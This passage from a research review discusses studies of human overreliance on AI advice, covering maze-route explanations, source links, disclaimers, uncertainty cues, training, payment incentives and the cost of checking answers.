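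Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that explanations failed in such experiments because checking them took about as much effort as doing the task. For example, a person more or less has to read a whole review to check whether the highlighted words represent it fairly.

They tested the argument with mazes. An AI told 340 people which exit was the right one and was wrong about a fifth of the time. Half of the participants also saw its route highlighted, so they could check whether it crossed a wall. The highlighting made no clear difference to overreliance in small and medium mazes. In the largest mazes, 50 squares by 50, it reduced overreliance and raised accuracy. Following a coloured line through a maze that size is fairly quick compared with solving it, which is slow.

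Another 170 people received the route as a written list of directions ("left, left, up"). They overrelied more than people who saw the coloured line and about as much as people who got no explanation. Both explanations contained the same information, but the list was much harder to check.

A chatbot's explanation is rarely as easy to check as tracing the highlighted route. Its explanation of why two drugs are safe together may be fluent and consistent but leave out the one fact that matters. A link to the official warning for each drug would make checking easier, because it gives the reader something to compare with the answer.

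Romeo and Conti's review, which covered 19,774 participants, similarly found that explanations may make a system more acceptable but often do not improve decisions or reduce automation bias. Both very simple explanations and technical or demanding ones can reinforce misplaced trust, especially among less experienced professionals who know little about AI. Romeo and Conti recommend explanations that push people to verify the output themselves. However, their review excluded conference papers, which make up much of the research on chatbots.

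### Source links, doubts and warnings

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, compared explanations with source links. They gave 308 people eight hard factual questions, each with an answer from an invented chatbot called Theta. Half the answers were wrong. Some came with an explanation, some with three links, some with both and some with neither. The last column of the table uses these rates to estimate d′, which measures how well people told right answers from wrong ones:

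| Answer came with | Right answers followed | Wrong answers followed | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 67.2% | 78.2% | −0.33 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −0.17 |
| Links | 73.4% | 68.2% | 0.15 |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 0.10 |

Some scores are negative because Kim and colleagues deliberately chose questions that most people get wrong, so the wrong answers often looked more plausible than the right ones.

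Explanations made people more likely to accept both right and wrong answers. Links made people more likely to accept right answers and less likely to accept wrong ones, but they still followed more than two thirds of the wrong answers that came with links. They were also more confident in their final answers when links were present, even when the chatbot was wrong.

Most participants (189 of 308) never opened a link. When the chatbot was wrong, people who opened one answered correctly 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who didn't. The difference is surprisingly small, given that the linked pages were mostly accurate, and it may partly reflect other differences between people who chose to click and those who didn't. Participants opened a link for about a quarter of the answers that had them, far more often than the Google users in Pew's browsing records did. Links therefore probably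 help less in everyday searching than they did in this study.

Three of the wrong explanations contradicted themselves. According to one, more than two thirds of South America's people live in Brazil, but it also gave Brazil's population as about 213 million and the continent's as about 430 million. People accepted about 70% of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations, compared with 83% of those with consistent ones. So the contradictions helped, but most people missed or ignored them, even though the texts were under 180 words.

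Other designs tell users directly that the AI may be wrong. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, tested three remedies on 400 people, who answered two difficult LSAT questions, saw advice from GPT-4o and then answered again. Some of the advice ended with a disclaimer reminding people to verify it. Some had red and pink highlighting on words the model was less sure of. Some argued for an answer without stating it, so that people had to work out which one it meant. The rates in the table cover people whose first answer differed from the AI's:

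| Advice | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 66% | 56% | 0.26 |
| With a disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 0.70 |
| With uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% | 0.36 |
| With the answer left implicit | 58% | 37% | 0.53 |

Overreliance was lowest with the highlighting and the implicit answer, but people in those groups also followed less of the good advice, although those drops could have been due to chance. By the researchers' own measure, only the disclaimer reliably improved the balance between rejecting bad advice and following good advice. That result is fragile, because it was the only one of a dozen such comparisons to show an improvement. None of the remedies improved the balance when the same people estimated how many beans were in a jar. Bo and colleagues also expect people to learn to ignore a disclaimer that appears under every answer.

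In *Fakes of Varying Shades* (2024), people who were warned before reading were better at spotting text that a language model had made up, and did not become more suspicious of genuine text. But a warning doesn't show readers where the errors are, and those who were warned still detected only 32% of minor fabrications and 57% of major ones.

A chatbot can show people where to check by expressing doubt about particular answers. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) describes an experiment in which people relied less on wrong answers that expressed doubt ("I'm not sure, but..."), although the effect depended on the phrasing. A Microsoft review of about 50 papers (2024) lists such first-person doubts among the strategies that help, along with explanations designed to help people verify answers and having the AI criticize its own answers. Confidence percentages are more precise, but *When Should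 I Trust This?* (2026) cites research showing that people can find them hard to interpret and act on.

The level of detail in an uncertainty display may matter less. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) compared a chatbot that had no such display with three that marked uncertainty at different levels, from single words to the whole answer. People's average confidence in the answers was between 3.4 and 3.6 out of 5 in all four groups. Any such display also works only if the model's uncertainty is higher when it is wrong, and some leading models still often guess when they lack the relevant information.

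### Training and rewards

Teachers of AI skills seldom find out whether their students catch more errors. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Misalignment Between Educators' Testing and End Users' Behavior*, point out that the evidence for training educators comes mostly from self-reports, knowledge tests and interviews. Good scores on such tests may not carry over to behaviour. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), people who played the role of a language model during training scored 55.2 on an AI literacy scale, while an untrained group scored 51.4. But the trained group did no better on the questions about recognising and resisting persuasion by AI. Training also did not fully protect the physicians in Pakistan from ChatGPT's errors.

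Knowledge of the task helps somewhat. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), tutors and online workers made decisions about tutoring using AI labels. When the label was wrong, the tutors were wrong 66% of the time and the online workers 76%.

Training might work better if it taught people a way of working. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) recorded 77 people as they did three tasks with a chatbot that gave plausible misinformation. The people it misled least tended to read the task carefully at the start, check the chatbot's response and then work more independently, while those it misled most kept going back to the response. The people who were misled least may have been more capable to begin with, so the study doesn't establish that teaching their habits to others would protect them.

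The evidence for rewards is stronger. In one of their maze experiments, with 114 people, Vasconcelos and colleagues found that overreliance fell as the payment for a correct answer rose. When Shaw and Nave combined payment with immediate feedback, people rejected more wrong answers without rejecting more right ones. But an employer can reward accuracy only if someone eventually learns the right answer.

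### Which checks are worth the time?

*Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*, in Communications of the ACM, cites an analysis of more than 100 studies which found that people generally prefer to avoid mental effort. *Making Generative AI Workable at Work* (2026), a study of small businesses in Kenya and Nigeria, argues that checking AI output, rather than generating it, often limits what workers can do with AI. Asking people to check everything therefore uses up their limited capacity for checking, and they probably won't do it for long.

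The time in Kim and colleagues' experiment gives a rough idea of the cost. People spent about a minute longer on a question when they opened a link, and were about 13 points more likely to be right if the chatbot was wrong. If links caused that whole difference and a chatbot was wrong once in 20 answers, people would spend about 160 minutes reading sources for each error they avoided. Only a serious error would justify that. (The sum leaves out the right answers that links helped people accept.)

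Some checks take much less effort than that. A programmer can run a test, and a lawyer can look up whether a cited case exists. Like the highlighted maze, these checks let a person verify the AI's answer without redoing the work, and they are worth doing even at modest stakes. Answering before seeing the AI's suggestion takes far more effort. It suits decisions where the person has real skill and a wrong recommendation could do serious harm, such as a diagnosis.

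People can also save time by checking where errors are most likely. Bansal and colleagues split each set of 50 reviews in half by how confident the AI was. The less confident half contained seven of the AI's eight errors. A person who double-checked only that half would find an error in about every fourth review, compared with one in 25 in the other half.

It worked so well partly because the researchers had first adjusted the AI's confidence scores to match its real accuracy. A chatbot's confident tone is a much poorer guide to its accuracy. Bansal and colleagues also tried showing people arguments for both answers whenever the AI's confidence score was low. People then agreed with the AI less in those cases, but their overall accuracy did not reliably improve.

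Much less evidence comes from workplaces than from online experiments. *Missing Pieces* (2024) followed gig drivers who used an AI decision aid in their own work. Drivers who saw a range instead of a single estimate trusted the aid more before they used it (4.18 versus 3.34), but by the end of the study the two groups trusted it about equally. The study measured trust, so it can't show whether the ranges helped drivers reject bad estimates.

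In a field experiment at Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer, an AI assistant made customer service faster and raised customers' ratings, but did not reduce how often customers had to try again, according to *Generative AI in Action* (2026). A manager who looked only at the ratings would have concluded that the staff were solving more problems. The paper suggests giving feedback to top performers whose work suffered with the assistant, but does not test this. A company could test such feedback by giving it to randomly chosen staff, then counting both the AI errors that reach customers and the correct suggestions that staff reject.
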